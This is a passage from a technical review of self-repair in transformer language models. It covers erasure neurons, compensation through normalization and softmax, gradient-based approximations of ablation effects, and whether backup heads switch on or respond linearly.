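In the three smaller models, the response was larger than the loss, so the logit difference in favor of the correct name was slightly higher after the ablation. The three larger models recovered less than half of the loss. One reason is that smaller models have more suppression that an ablation can reduce. Copy suppression heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.1 in the intact 410M model but by only 0.2 in the 12B model.

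The larger models do have heads that compensate, but their contributions are harder to see in the total. In the 12B model, the attention heads outside the ablated and suppressing groups together added only 0.07 after the ablation. But when Gupta and colleagues froze the heads that compensated most, the loss grew by 0.30. They suggest that other heads may have changed in the opposite direction and cancelled much of the compensation, but they haven't tested this. The 0.30 also includes any effect the frozen heads would have had on later components.

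### Erasure neurons

McGrath and colleagues had found that late MLP layers often lower the top token's logit, and lower it less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda found single neurons in these layers that behave this way. An erasure neuron responds to an earlier component's output by lowering a logit that the component raised, as N does in the toy erasure circuit.

The definition requires the head to causally affect the neuron. If a third component separately caused the head to raise a logit and the neuron to lower it, ablating the head would leave the neuron's output unchanged, and there would be no self-repair. An erasure neuron must therefore have a negative direct effect and also subtract less after the ablation. The negative direct effect alone is not enough to identify one, especially since contributions against the predicted token are common in the models that Oskin measured.

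Head L10H11 in Pythia-160M sits just before the model's final MLP layer. Rushing and Nanda ablated this head and kept the 2% of tokens on which that MLP layer contributed most to self-repair. For each of these tokens, they identified the neuron in the layer that contributed most to self-repair. This neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation.

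The MLP layer as a whole nearly always raised the correct token's logit on the same tokens. An MLP layer's total effect can therefore mask erasure by single neurons, just as an attention layer's total can mask erasure by a negative head. Suppose one neuron subtracts 0.6 while the others add 2.0, so the layer adds 1.4. If the neuron subtracts only 0.2 after the ablation, the layer adds 1.8 and looks like a backup.

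To see how concentrated self-repair is, Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in each of four models and ranked the neurons in the final MLP layer by how much each contributed to self-repair on each token. In Llama-7B, where that layer has 11,008 neurons, they ablated head L30H8 on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The top neuron alone made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of instances.

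However, they chose the top neuron separately for each token, so this figure describes the largest of thousands of changes. Some neuron would rank first even if the changes were random. Comparing the top neuron with the one that changed most in the harmful direction would better show how unusual it is.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the final layer barely change when a head is ablated, while the other 40% have small changes that largely cancel but have a substantial absolute total. When they ablated head L17H4 in Pythia-410M, the 1,000 neurons that contributed most to self-repair accounted for only about half of the total absolute change in a layer of 4,096 neurons. Because of this cancellation, a few neurons can seem to account for more than all of the self-repair. For example, if five neurons add 0.6 and hundreds of others together subtract 0.3, the layer's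 net response is 0.3, and the five neurons account for 200% of it.

The neurons involved also differ between prompts. For L10H11, Rushing and Nanda took the tokens with the most self-repair and listed the ten neurons that contributed most on each. No neuron was in the top ten on more than 16% of these tokens, so the layer has no fixed group of repair neurons. But at least one neuron recurs far more often than chance would predict, since a random draw of ten from the layer's 3,072 neurons would include each neuron on only about 0.3% of tokens.

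Rushing and Nanda suggest a link with suppression neurons, which lower the probability of a group of related tokens. Different neurons would then erase different kinds of predictions. This would fit their informal observation that the same neurons often respond throughout a prompt but not across prompts.

Anti-erasure explains only part of the final MLP layer's response, and how much it explains seems to differ between models. In GPT-2 small and the two Pythia models, nearly all of the neurons that ranked highest for self-repair typically lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model, but in Llama-7B only the top-ranked neuron did. Neurons further down the ranking that weren't lowering this logit had no suppression to remove, so they must have helped by adding new support, as a backup would.

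### Early heads and intermediate features

Rushing and Nanda studied only the repair of direct effects, which they describe as a strong limitation. An early head may supply information that later heads need while adding almost nothing to the logits directly. For such a head, $D$ is about zero, so $R$ is about $-T$.

Suppose $T$ would be 1.0 if nothing replaced the head. Then $R = -1.0$, which looks like breakage. If another head supplies half of the missing information, $T$ falls to 0.5 and $R$ rises to −0.5, which still looks like breakage. If the other head supplies all of it, $T$ and $R$ are both zero, as they would be for a head that does nothing. The measure cannot detect compensation in either of the last two cases, because $D$ doesn't show how much the model would lose without it.

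Direct effects can be a poor guide to importance for whole layers too. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) compares the direct effects of layers, and of their attention and MLP parts, with the effects of removing their outputs, and reports correlations between 0.04 and 0.18, averaged over layers. Ahmad and colleagues argue that direct effects become less informative with distance from the output, and that this is why researchers had found compensating components only in late layers. Self-repair could therefore appear concentrated in late heads partly because of how it is measured.

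Erasure also happens earlier in the model. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) examines a four-layer model in which six of the eight heads in layer 2 together remove 90.7% of what head L0H2 wrote to the residual stream. When the researchers prevented these heads from reading L0H2's output through their values, 91% of that output remained in the stream after the layer's attention, compared with 12% in the normal run. A calculation of L0H2's direct effect would assume that its output reaches the end of the model intact.

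Patrawala and colleagues found that cancellation between neighbouring layers is selective. They estimated how a layer responds to small changes in its input, then examined the fifty directions in which the previous layer wrote most strongly. These directions accounted for at least 15% of the variance in the previous layer's output. The layer cancelled some of them almost completely and reinforced others. Measuring self-repair through logits can miss much of this activity.

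Rushing and Nanda observed that previous-token and induction heads, which do much of their work through later components, did not seem to show self-repair. They call this observation anecdotal, and later evidence suggests that induction heads do show it. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), mean-ablating the five strongest induction heads in each of several models removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the model's gain from induction. The losses were smallest in GPT-2 large (3.6%) and GPT-2 medium (4.7%), which the paper attributes to compensation. These losses could also be small because many other induction heads were already doing the same work in the intact model, which would be overdetermination.

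Gong and colleagues use a measure that can tell these apart because it does not require the ablated heads to have a direct effect. They ablate a group of heads, then freeze one other head at its intact output and record how much further performance falls. Performance falls further if the frozen head was compensating, whether directly on the logits or through later components, and does not change if the head does the same work as before the ablation. They applied this to name mover, S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads. Their method for predicting which heads compensate agreed with the measurements in 11 of 12 tests, but only weakly, with an average rank agreement of 0.123.

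## Compensation produced by normalization and softmax

Some of the compensation for an ablated component comes from normalization and softmax rather than from another component taking over. Normalization divides the residual stream by its own size, so removing one part of the stream enlarges the rest. Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so removing one weight increases the others.

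### How normalization restores a lost logit

The simplest case is a head in the last layer of a Pythia model, where only the final normalization can respond to an ablation. Let $S$ be the normalization factor $\sigma$ in the intact run and $S'$ its value after the ablation. The ablation changes the head's direct effect by $\Delta D$, and the model then divides by $S'$ instead of $S$, so the new logit is $(S/S')(\text{logit} + \Delta D)$. Subtracting the old logit gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive:

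$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

Both changes are ablated minus intact values, so $\Delta\text{logit} = -T$, and $\Delta D$ is about $-D$.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ablation shrinks the stream so that $S/S' = 1.02$. Then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = 0.02 \times 15 + 1.02 \times (-0.5) = 0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$$

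The logit falls by 0.21 and not by 0.5, so $R = 0.29$.

A 2% change can offset more than half of the loss because it applies to the whole logit, most of which comes from other components. The amount restored therefore depends little on how much the head contributed. If the head had contributed only 0.1 and the stream had shrunk by the same percentage, the logit would have risen by about 0.2.

The final normalization multiplies every token's logit by the same factor. Apart from any constants the model adds, this can change how confident the model is but not which token ranks first. It also changes a logit difference less than a large single logit. With a ratio of 1.02, the average logit difference of 3.56 on the sentences about Mary and John would grow by 0.07. Studies that track the logit of one token are therefore more exposed to this kind of compensation.

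The formula covers only the final normalization. These models also normalize the residual stream before each attention and MLP layer, so ablating an earlier component enlarges everything else in the input to later ones. If the later components' outputs change as a result, the change looks like their own response to the ablation.

### Why ablation shrinks the stream, and when

Let $h$ be the head's output, $\tilde{h}$ its replacement and $q$ the rest of the stream. The ablation changes the squared size of the stream from

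$$|q|^2 + 2\,q\cdot h + |h|^2 \quad\text{to}\quad |q|^2 + 2\,q\cdot\tilde{h} + |\tilde{h}|^2$$

Rushing and Nanda suggest that the middle term is the main reason for the shrinkage. Components often write in similar directions, especially on tokens where the head has a large direct effect. An output taken from unrelated text is unlikely to align with the rest of the residual stream in the same way.

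The last term depends on the type of ablation. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with one of roughly the usual size. Zero ablation removes the output, which reduces the norm of the residual stream even if the output is at right angles to the rest of the stream. Mean ablation tends to fall in between, because outputs that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged.

The measurements follow this order. Rushing and Nanda ablated head L11H2, in the last layer of Pythia-160M, across a million tokens and kept the 2% on which the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio $S/S'$ was above one on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

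Zero-ablating a last-layer head can shrink the residual stream by around 5%. If the logit is 15 and the head's direct effect is 0.5, that would raise the logit by 0.26. Rushing and Nanda saw this in another last-layer head of Pythia-160M, where zero ablation sometimes increased the correct token's logit even though the head had contributed positively to it. But the type of ablation doesn't always matter this much. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 small, all three types changed the normalization factor by similar amounts.

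### A rough 30% and a ceiling of 4.5%

When a head in an earlier layer is ablated, other components respond too, so Rushing and Nanda had to separate their contribution from that of normalization. They added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, and attributed the rest of $R$ to the final normalization. By this measure, normalization restored an average of around 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers and models.

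The estimate is very rough because it relies on the clipped percentages discussed earlier. Rushing and Nanda also describe it inconsistently, as a share of the direct effect in their results and as a share of self-repair in their discussion. These shares can be quite different. If the direct effect $D$ is 0.5, self-repair $R$ is 0.3, and normalization accounts for 0.15, then normalization restores 30% of the direct effect but produces 50% of the self-repair. Their calculation supports only the first description. They treat the number as a sign that the effect exists and is not trivial.

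Ahmad and colleagues report that normalization explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked in their true-or-false task. This is compatible with the much higher figure of 30% because they measured the change in one later neuron's contribution rather than how much of a whole logit survived.

The 4.5% figure comes from a neuron in a Qwen model. In the intact model, the neuron lowered the score for the correct verdict by 2.86, and its contribution rose by 6.94 after the intervention. The change in normalization multiplied everything in the residual stream by 0.890. This alone would have raised the neuron's contribution by $0.11 \times 2.86$, or about 0.31, which is 4.5% of 6.94. But the same factor would lower a logit of 15 by 1.65. Rushing and Nanda's figure includes this effect on the rest of the logit, while the 4.5% figure does not.

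The interventions also differ, because Ahmad and colleagues pushed the activations of two neurons towards the values they take on a statement with the opposite answer, rather than deleting anything. In this case they pushed four times as far as a real statement would. Such a push can enlarge the stream, as it did here. With values from real statements, the largest share they found was 0.6%. They say their bound doesn't carry over to deletion, and that experiments which delete a component still need to control for normalization.

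### Attention self-repair

Softmax turns a head's attention scores, one per position, into its weights, so lowering one score raises the weights of all the other positions. If those positions hold the same information, the head's output hardly changes. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. In their example, three positions have weights [0.5, 0.5, 0] and values [1, 1, 0], and ablating a score moves its weight elsewhere:

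| Scores ablated | Weights | Output of the head |
|---|---|---|
| None | [0.5, 0.5, 0] | 1 |
| First | [0, 1, 0] | 1 |
| Second | [1, 0, 0] | 1 |
| First and second | [0, 0, 1] | 0 |

Removing either score alone doesn't change the output, but together the scores determine it. Removing the first weight while freezing the second at 0.5 would lower the output to 0.5. In the terms used for components, each score therefore has a direct effect of 0.5 and a total effect of zero.

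This kind of compensation hides the importance of earlier components that help set the scores through queries and keys, but not of components that supply the values. Zeroing the value at the first position lowers the output to 0.5 because the weights depend only on the scores, which don't change.

How much the softmax hides also depends on where a component acts. A component that writes to the key at the first position changes only that position's score, so ablating it has no effect in this example. One that writes to the query can change both scores, and ablating it may move the head's attention to the third position, in which case an ordinary ablation would detect the component.

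### Estimating ablations with gradients

Ablating every component separately takes one run of the model for each. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out that the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching avoids most of this cost by using a gradient to estimate the total effect:

$$\hat{T} = (c - \tilde{c})\cdot\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}$$

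where $c$ is the component's intact output, $\tilde{c}$ its replacement and $\ell$ the logit or other score of interest. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all components at once.

The gradient includes the response of the normalization factor. For a last-layer head with output $h$ in a stream $r$, and treating $\sigma$ as proportional to the size of $r$, the estimate for zero ablation is

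$$\hat{T} = D - \ell\,\frac{r\cdot h}{|r|^2}$$

The subtracted term is the compensation from normalization. If we apply the formula to every component's direct route to the logits, the direct effects add up to the whole logit (again ignoring constants), but the estimates add up to zero. This is because scaling the whole stream doesn't change a normalized output, so the gradient in that direction is zero.

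For softmax, let $a_j$ be the score at position $j$, $s_j$ its weight and $g_j = \partial \ell/\partial s_j$ the effect on the logit of a small increase in that weight alone. Raising $a_j$ raises $s_j$ at the rate $s_j(1 - s_j)$ and lowers every other weight $s_k$ at the rate $s_j s_k$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_j} = s_j(1-s_j)\,g_j - \sum_{k\neq j} s_j s_k\, g_k$$

The weights add up to one, so $1 - s_j$ is the sum of the other weights, and the expression becomes

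$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_{k\neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Each term is small if position $k$ has little weight or is about as useful as position $j$. When all the positions with substantial weight are equally useful, every term is small, so the gradient is close to zero no matter how useful those positions are.

Weights are never exactly zero in practice, so take [0.49, 0.49, 0.02], with the logit equal to the head's output. The gradient for the first score is $0.49 \times 0.02 = 0.0098$. Removing that score lowers the output by about 0.02, while removing both of the first two lowers it by 0.98. Both the gradient and the ablation of a single score therefore understate how much the two scores contribute together.

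Gradients can also miss effects that an ordinary ablation would find. Suppose two positions have weights of 0.99 and 0.01 and values of 1 and 0. If another input reverses the weights, the output falls by 0.98. But softmax is nearly flat at a weight of 0.99, so the gradient predicts a fall of only about 0.09. This problem, called saturation, needs a different correction than attention self-repair does.

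### AtP\* and GradDrop

Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, makes two changes to attribution patching, one of which is to calculate the new attention weights exactly for queries and keys and use the gradient only from there on. This fixes saturation and takes less compute than two extra forward passes, but it doesn't fix attention self-repair. In the example with weights [0.5, 0.5, 0], replacing the first score changes the weights by [−0.5, 0.5, 0], so with values [1, 1, 0] the estimated effect is still zero. AtP\* is meant to reproduce the results of single ablations, so zero is the correct answer for that purpose.

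The other change, GradDrop, deals with cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component's direct effect is 1.0 and later layers compensate for 0.9 of it, so $T = 0.1$. If the gradient overestimates the compensation by 10%, the estimate of $T$ falls to 0.01, and the component appears to have almost no effect.

GradDrop reduces this risk as follows:

1. It chooses one layer and sets the gradient through that layer to zero, which is equivalent to freezing the layer at its intact output.
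2. It computes the estimate for every component again.
3. It repeats this for each layer, adds up the absolute values of the estimates, and divides by one less than the number of layers, because dropping a component's own layer removes its estimate altogether.

Suppose a model has 12 layers and all of the compensation above goes through one of them. Dropping that layer gives 1.0, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.01. The result is $1.1/11 = 0.1$. This matches the true effect only by coincidence, since GradDrop would have given 0.18 without the 10% error. But GradDrop is mainly meant to keep such components near the top of a list that researchers then check with real ablations.

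Kramár and colleagues tested this on neurons in Pythia-12B, using a prompt that asks for the country of a city. Of the three badly underestimated neurons that GradDrop corrected most, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. The median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. So self-repair can shrink a neuron's total effect and also make gradient estimates of that effect less reliable. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its underestimate must have come from something else, perhaps cancellation between indirect routes.

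GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per layer, and it helps less when researchers average over many prompts, since the cancellation tends to differ between prompts. It also doesn't recover the direct effect. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that using $T$ as the target may hide components whose removal the model compensates for, and they expect GradDrop to help only to some degree. They add that finding large direct effects doesn't require an approximation, since they take little compute to calculate exactly.

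### The three changes in GIM

Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), is instead meant to estimate the effect of ablating several interacting parts together. It leaves the forward pass unchanged and modifies the backward pass in three ways.

It recomputes softmax at a temperature of 2, dividing the scores by 2 first. This flattens the weights, so positions with different values count for more. Weights of [0.49, 0.49, 0.02] become about [0.45, 0.45, 0.09], and the gradient formula then gives 0.042 instead of 0.0098. That is still far below the joint effect of 0.98, but an important score is less likely to disappear from the ranking.

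GIM also treats the normalization factor as a constant, which removes the subtracted term in the earlier formula for $\hat{T}$.

Finally, GIM divides gradients by two wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input, which corrects for double counting rather than compensation. If an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180, and setting the input to zero removes 180. The gradient estimate is 360 because it counts the product once through the query and again through the key. Edin and colleagues admit that halving is a crude correction. If a component affects only the query, the original estimate is correct and halving makes it too small.

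The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. One of its scores is the average share of the model's performance kept by circuits of increasing size, each built from the connections that a method ranks highest. GIM averaged 2.13 on this score over eleven combinations of model and task, compared with 1.56 for the best of the other methods tested on all eleven. It scored highest on every combination except the name task in GPT-2 small, where it scored 2.24 and ablating each connection separately scored 2.30.

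A score above one means that the circuits outperform the full model, which can happen when they leave out parts that work against the correct answer, such as negative heads. The score therefore rewards methods that separate helpful parts from harmful ones. A second score measures how closely the circuits match the full model's performance, and on it GIM only tied with the best alternative, at 0.07. Edin and colleagues object that this second score doesn't account for signs and penalizes methods for detecting harmful parts. They may be right, but an explanation of what the whole model does should include its harmful parts.

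They also checked the softmax correction against real joint ablations. In Llama-3.2 1B, on a fact-checking task, they selected cases where several positions received attention and had similar effects on the output. Ablating the two largest scores together usually had a larger effect than the sum of the separate ablations, and gradients at the higher temperature matched the joint effect better than ordinary gradients did. Other models and datasets gave similar results.

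This is good evidence that attention self-repair occurs in real models, but weaker evidence of how common it is. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input, on average between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset, but a model's heads have a huge number of chances to produce one in a long text. The match with joint ablation is also less surprising than it looks, because they developed the correction by choosing techniques that approximated joint ablation well.

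The softmax correction may not be the main reason for GIM's results. To compare the three changes, Edin and colleagues removed each in turn on a cheaper task, ranking the input tokens by importance. The scores below are for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and measure how much the output changes as the top-ranked tokens are replaced:

| Version of GIM | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
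| All three changes | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Without the higher temperature | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Without frozen normalization | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Without divided gradients | 0.09 | 0.47 |

For some other combinations of model and dataset, removing the higher temperature improved the score. Edin and colleagues expect the results to carry over to finding circuits, but they didn't repeat the comparison for that task.

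GIM also assumes that any change to the model affects all the interacting scores at once. As Edin and colleagues say, whether to estimate a joint or an individual effect depends on the causal question, and the assumption will sometimes be wrong. Real joint ablations and conditional ablation scores avoid this assumption but require many more runs.

### What freezing normalization gives up

Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing normalization while ablating. With normalization frozen, $T$ better measures what the ablated component and the components that respond to it contribute to the answer. But $T$ then no longer describes what the model would do without the component, because normalization would ordinarily rescale the residual stream.

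For the same reason, freezing can make gradient estimates of real ablations worse. Kramár and colleagues analysed a toy model that only normalizes its input. Freezing improved the estimates when the replacement was about the same size as the original but pointed in a very different direction, and mostly made them worse when the two were close. Replacing one head or neuron changes the stream only slightly, so they expect freezing to be generally unhelpful for such replacements and more useful for replacing the entire stream.

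Results from real models are more favourable, at least for larger components. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) holds normalization factors and attention weights constant, along with parts of the activation functions. On the name task in GPT-2 large, this raised the correlation between the estimated and actual effects of replacing MLP outputs from 0.006 to 0.956. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from normalization. The estimates were also compared with the effects of replacing one component at a time, so a high correlation means that they reproduce ordinary ablation scores, including any compensation in those scores.

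Holding attention weights constant leaves out every effect a component has by changing where later heads attend, which is mainly how the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work. GIM adjusts the softmax gradient instead of removing it, which has the advantage of keeping these effects.

Freezing normalization similarly leaves out any effect a component has by changing the size of the stream. A component could make the model less confident by writing a large vector that favours no particular token, which would increase $\sigma$ and shrink every logit. With $\sigma$ frozen, ablating that component would seem to have no effect.

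## Whether backups switch on or were already pushing the other way

Backup heads contribute more after an ablation than before it, for which there are two explanations. Gong and colleagues describe a backup as dormant in the intact model until the ablation switches it on. They show that, in principle, a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model, whether one looks at its activation, at how the output depends on it or at the effect of ablating it alone. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that the later component always responds to the earlier one's signal in the same way, usually by opposing it, and that ablation leaves it with less to oppose.

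An ordinary ablation can't distinguish between these accounts. It measures the later component only twice, once with the earlier component intact and once without it, and either a switch or a linear response could fit both measurements. To see the shape of the response, researchers have to vary the strength of the signal they remove.

### A scale for the strength of a signal

Ahmad and colleagues did this on a task in which the model classifies statements as true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome". They measured the verdict as the average logit of the words for the correct answer minus the average logit of the words for the wrong answer. They kept only pairs where the model classified both statements correctly.

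The study examined instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In each model, it found one or two "core" neurons that account for much of the verdict. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement removed 53–57% of the verdict margin.

Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on the statement in the prompt and $a'$ its activation on the partner. The experiments set the neuron to

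$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a+a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a-a'}{2}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal activation. At $\lambda = 0$ its activation is at the midpoint, which favours neither answer. At $\lambda = -1$ it has the partner's activation, so its signal points to the wrong answer.

Every replacement value $v$ that an ablation might use is a point on this scale:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}$$

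Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zero ablation gives $\lambda = -2$ on the true statement, which reverses the signal and doubles it, and $\lambda = 2$ on the false statement, which doubles the signal without reversing it. Mean ablation with an average of 2 gives $\lambda = 0$ on both statements, but it works less well for pairs that aren't centred on the average. If another pair has activations of 2.6 and 2.4, replacing the higher one with 2 gives $\lambda = -5$. In the real data, mean ablation produced $\lambda$ values as large as 5.1.

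In resample ablation, $\lambda$ depends on where the replacement activation comes from. On a true statement, an activation from another true statement gives a $\lambda$ near 1 and removes almost nothing, while one from a false statement gives a $\lambda$ of about −1. So with any of these methods, the researcher doesn't choose $\lambda$, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. This may explain some of the variation in self-repair between tokens.

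### The affine law

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later "directions" respond. A direction is a single neuron, or one of the fixed directions in which a head or MLP layer writes. At each $\lambda$, they replaced the direction's activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded how far the verdict margin fell. This is the direction's contribution, $E$, which is positive if the direction supports the correct verdict. For $\lambda$ between −1 and 1, they found that

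$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal, and the slope $\gamma$ is how strongly the direction responds to the core. A direction with a negative slope is called a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is called a relay.

A direction with own = 1 and $\gamma = -1$ contributes 0 in the intact model, 1 at $\lambda = 0$ and 2 at $\lambda = -1$. It responds to the core in the same way throughout, but in the intact model its opposition to the core happens to cancel what it adds by itself. This makes it look like a dormant backup that the ablation switched on.

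This law is the linear rule from the toy circuits with different names, where own is $b$ and $\gamma$ is $-e$. A fixed response therefore doesn't rule out a backup. The direction in the example can supply a full unit of the answer without the core. Only the value of own is relevant to whether a component can replace another, which is a separate question from whether it switches on.

The table compares this example with the toy erasure circuit and two real neurons. The values for the real neurons come from the fitted lines.

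| | Own | $\gamma$ | $E$ at $\lambda=1$ | $E$ at $\lambda=0$ | $E$ at $\lambda=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Toy erasure circuit | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Mistral, layer 24, neuron 4907 | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.188 |
| Qwen, layer 27, neuron 13033 | −1.790 | −1.162 | −2.952 | −1.790 | −0.628 |

The Mistral neuron behaves like the example on a much smaller scale. It contributes almost nothing in the intact model but supports the correct verdict once the core's signal is gone. The Qwen neuron opposes the correct verdict in all three columns. Removing the core's signal makes it oppose the verdict less, which counts as self-repair, but it doesn't give the model a second way to reach the answer. The strongest counterweight in each of the four models has a negative own value.

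Ahmad and colleagues emphasize that many counterweights cross zero and begin to support the correct answer as $\lambda$ decreases. If this happens only below $\lambda = 0$, it isn't evidence of a backup. The core supports the wrong answer in that range, so anything that opposes the core helps the correct one. The erasure circuit does this at $\lambda = -1$, even though it has no information of its own.

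### Results in four models

Ahmad and colleagues used only the weights to choose which directions to test, picking those that strongly raise or lower the logits of words for truth or falsity. Of these, 81 came after a core neuron and so could respond to it. They fitted a line to each direction's contributions at $\lambda = 1$, 0 and −1, using 478 to 598 pairs of statements per model. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions (52 counterweights and 16 relays).

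The lines were then tested on contributions measured at $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, which had not been used for fitting. They explained 91% of the variance for Llama, 90% for Qwen, 80% for Gemma and 65% for Mistral. The Mistral result depended on giving true and false statements separate intercepts. With a single intercept, the lines predicted worse than each direction's average.

The main counterweights responded in a similar way in versions of the models without instruction training, so pretraining must already produce them.

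Ahmad and colleagues also used the weights to measure how closely the core neuron's output vector matches the vectors through which each later direction reads the residual stream. This match correlated with the size of the slope in all four models, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82, which makes it less likely that the slopes are just an artefact of the intervention.

However, the match is unsigned, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also has a rank correlation of 0.68 to 0.86 with the size of a direction's contribution in the intact model, so it may identify directions that matter more, rather than specifically those that respond to the core.

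### How much a straight line shows

The new measurements at $\lambda = \pm\tfrac12$ lie between the ones used for fitting, so they test whether the response is smooth, not whether it is linear, since many smooth curves look straight over a short range. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this. When they joined neighbouring measurements with straight segments, the squared error (relative to measurement noise) was about a quarter of that for a single line, and with a quadratic curve it was about a sixth. The curvature is therefore real, though small. Below $\lambda = -1$ the response usually saturates, and only ten of the 68 directions stay on their lines.

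They also report that adding a quadratic term hardly changes the slopes. But their values of $\lambda$ are symmetric around zero, so the slope depends mostly on the difference between the two ends, and a quadratic term could not have changed it much.

A bigger problem is that the comparison with the partner statement can make a switch look like a straight line. When the experiment weakens the core's signal on the prompt, it also weakens it on the partner, which supplies the replacement activation. $E$ therefore depends on the difference between a neuron's activations on the two statements. Consider a neuron that is silent unless the core's activation falls below its midpoint, and then becomes active in proportion to the shortfall. If the core is normally more active on true statements, the neuron's activations are:

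| $\lambda$ | True statement | False partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ½ | 0 | ½ | −½ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −½ | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On the true statement, the neuron stays off until the core's signal is gone and then switches on, but the difference is exactly linear. If later layers pass on the neuron's output proportionally, $E$ will be linear too. So the straight lines on the true-or-false task don't show that the neurons themselves respond at a constant rate.

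The 68 of 81 also isn't the share of all components that behave this way, because every direction tested writes words about truth or falsity. And a slope test would miss some switches. A backup that becomes active whenever the core's signal is weak, whichever answer the core favoured, would contribute most at $\lambda = 0$ and little at either end, so its slope would be close to zero and it would be among the 13 directions that failed the test. Ahmad and colleagues treat those 13 as unresolved.

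### Ten heads in GPT-2 small

The name task in GPT-2 small is a better test in two respects. Other researchers had already chosen the heads, and for the main results Ahmad and colleagues took the replacement activations from the intact model's run on the partner sentence, so a switch would appear as a bend in the line. They made 300 pairs of sentences by exchanging the two names, and used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads from the published circuit come later and can respond:

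| Head | Usual description | $\gamma$ | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative head | −0.886 | yes |
| 11.2 | backup | −0.127 | yes |
| 10.2 | backup | −0.084 | yes |
| 11.6 | backup (not one of the original eight) | −0.058 | yes |
| 10.0 | name mover | −0.055 | yes |
| 11.10 | negative head | −0.035 | no |
| 11.9 | backup | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.10 | backup | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.6 | backup | −0.012 | no |
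| 10.1 | backup | −0.004 | no |

All seven heads that follow the law are counterweights. Head 10.7 has by far the largest slope, as copy suppression would predict. Head 11.10's response is curved, but it became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7's signal along with the core's. This fits the earlier finding that the two negative heads compensate for each other.

The evidence is much weaker for the heads most like backups. Heads 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 copy the correct name in the intact model, as the name movers do, but they have the three smallest slopes, and those for 10.1 and 10.6 are within two standard errors of zero. When the experiment also changed the core's signal in the run on the partner sentence, as was done on the true-or-false task, all ten heads had reliable slopes, so 10.1 and 10.6 may respond a little.

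The slopes also seem too small to explain the effect of deleting the name movers. Added together, the slopes of the six original backups in the table predict that their combined contribution should rise by about 0.26 when the core's signal falls from $\lambda = 1$ to 0. Gong and colleagues measured a rise of 1.11 for all eight backups when they deleted all three name movers. The two experiments differ in several ways. In particular, the first left name mover 10.0 free to respond, and its contributions include effects through later components. But the gap is large, about fourfold, and 10.0 can affect only the two backups in layer 11.

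One possible explanation is that exchanging names doesn't remove everything the backups respond to. The $\lambda$ scale includes every possible replacement for a neuron's activation, which is a single number, but a head's output is a vector, and the scale covers only the line between its outputs on two sentences. Anything those two outputs have in common therefore stays the same at every $\lambda$. McDougall and colleagues found that most backup heads respond mainly to some part of the name movers' output other than the direction that raises the name's logit. If that part only indicates that a head has copied some name, zero ablation would remove it, but it would still be there at $\lambda = 0$, and a backup that responds to it would not switch on.

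Vaidvanathan and colleagues provide separate evidence that the response is gradual, at least in total. They moved the output of head 9.9 step by step from its normal value to its value on another sentence, and found that the interaction between that head and the rest of the model grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. For S-inhibition head 8.6, the interaction also grew steadily, but with the opposite sign. These totals could still hide a switch in one backup, especially since head 10.7 accounts for so much of the response to the name movers.

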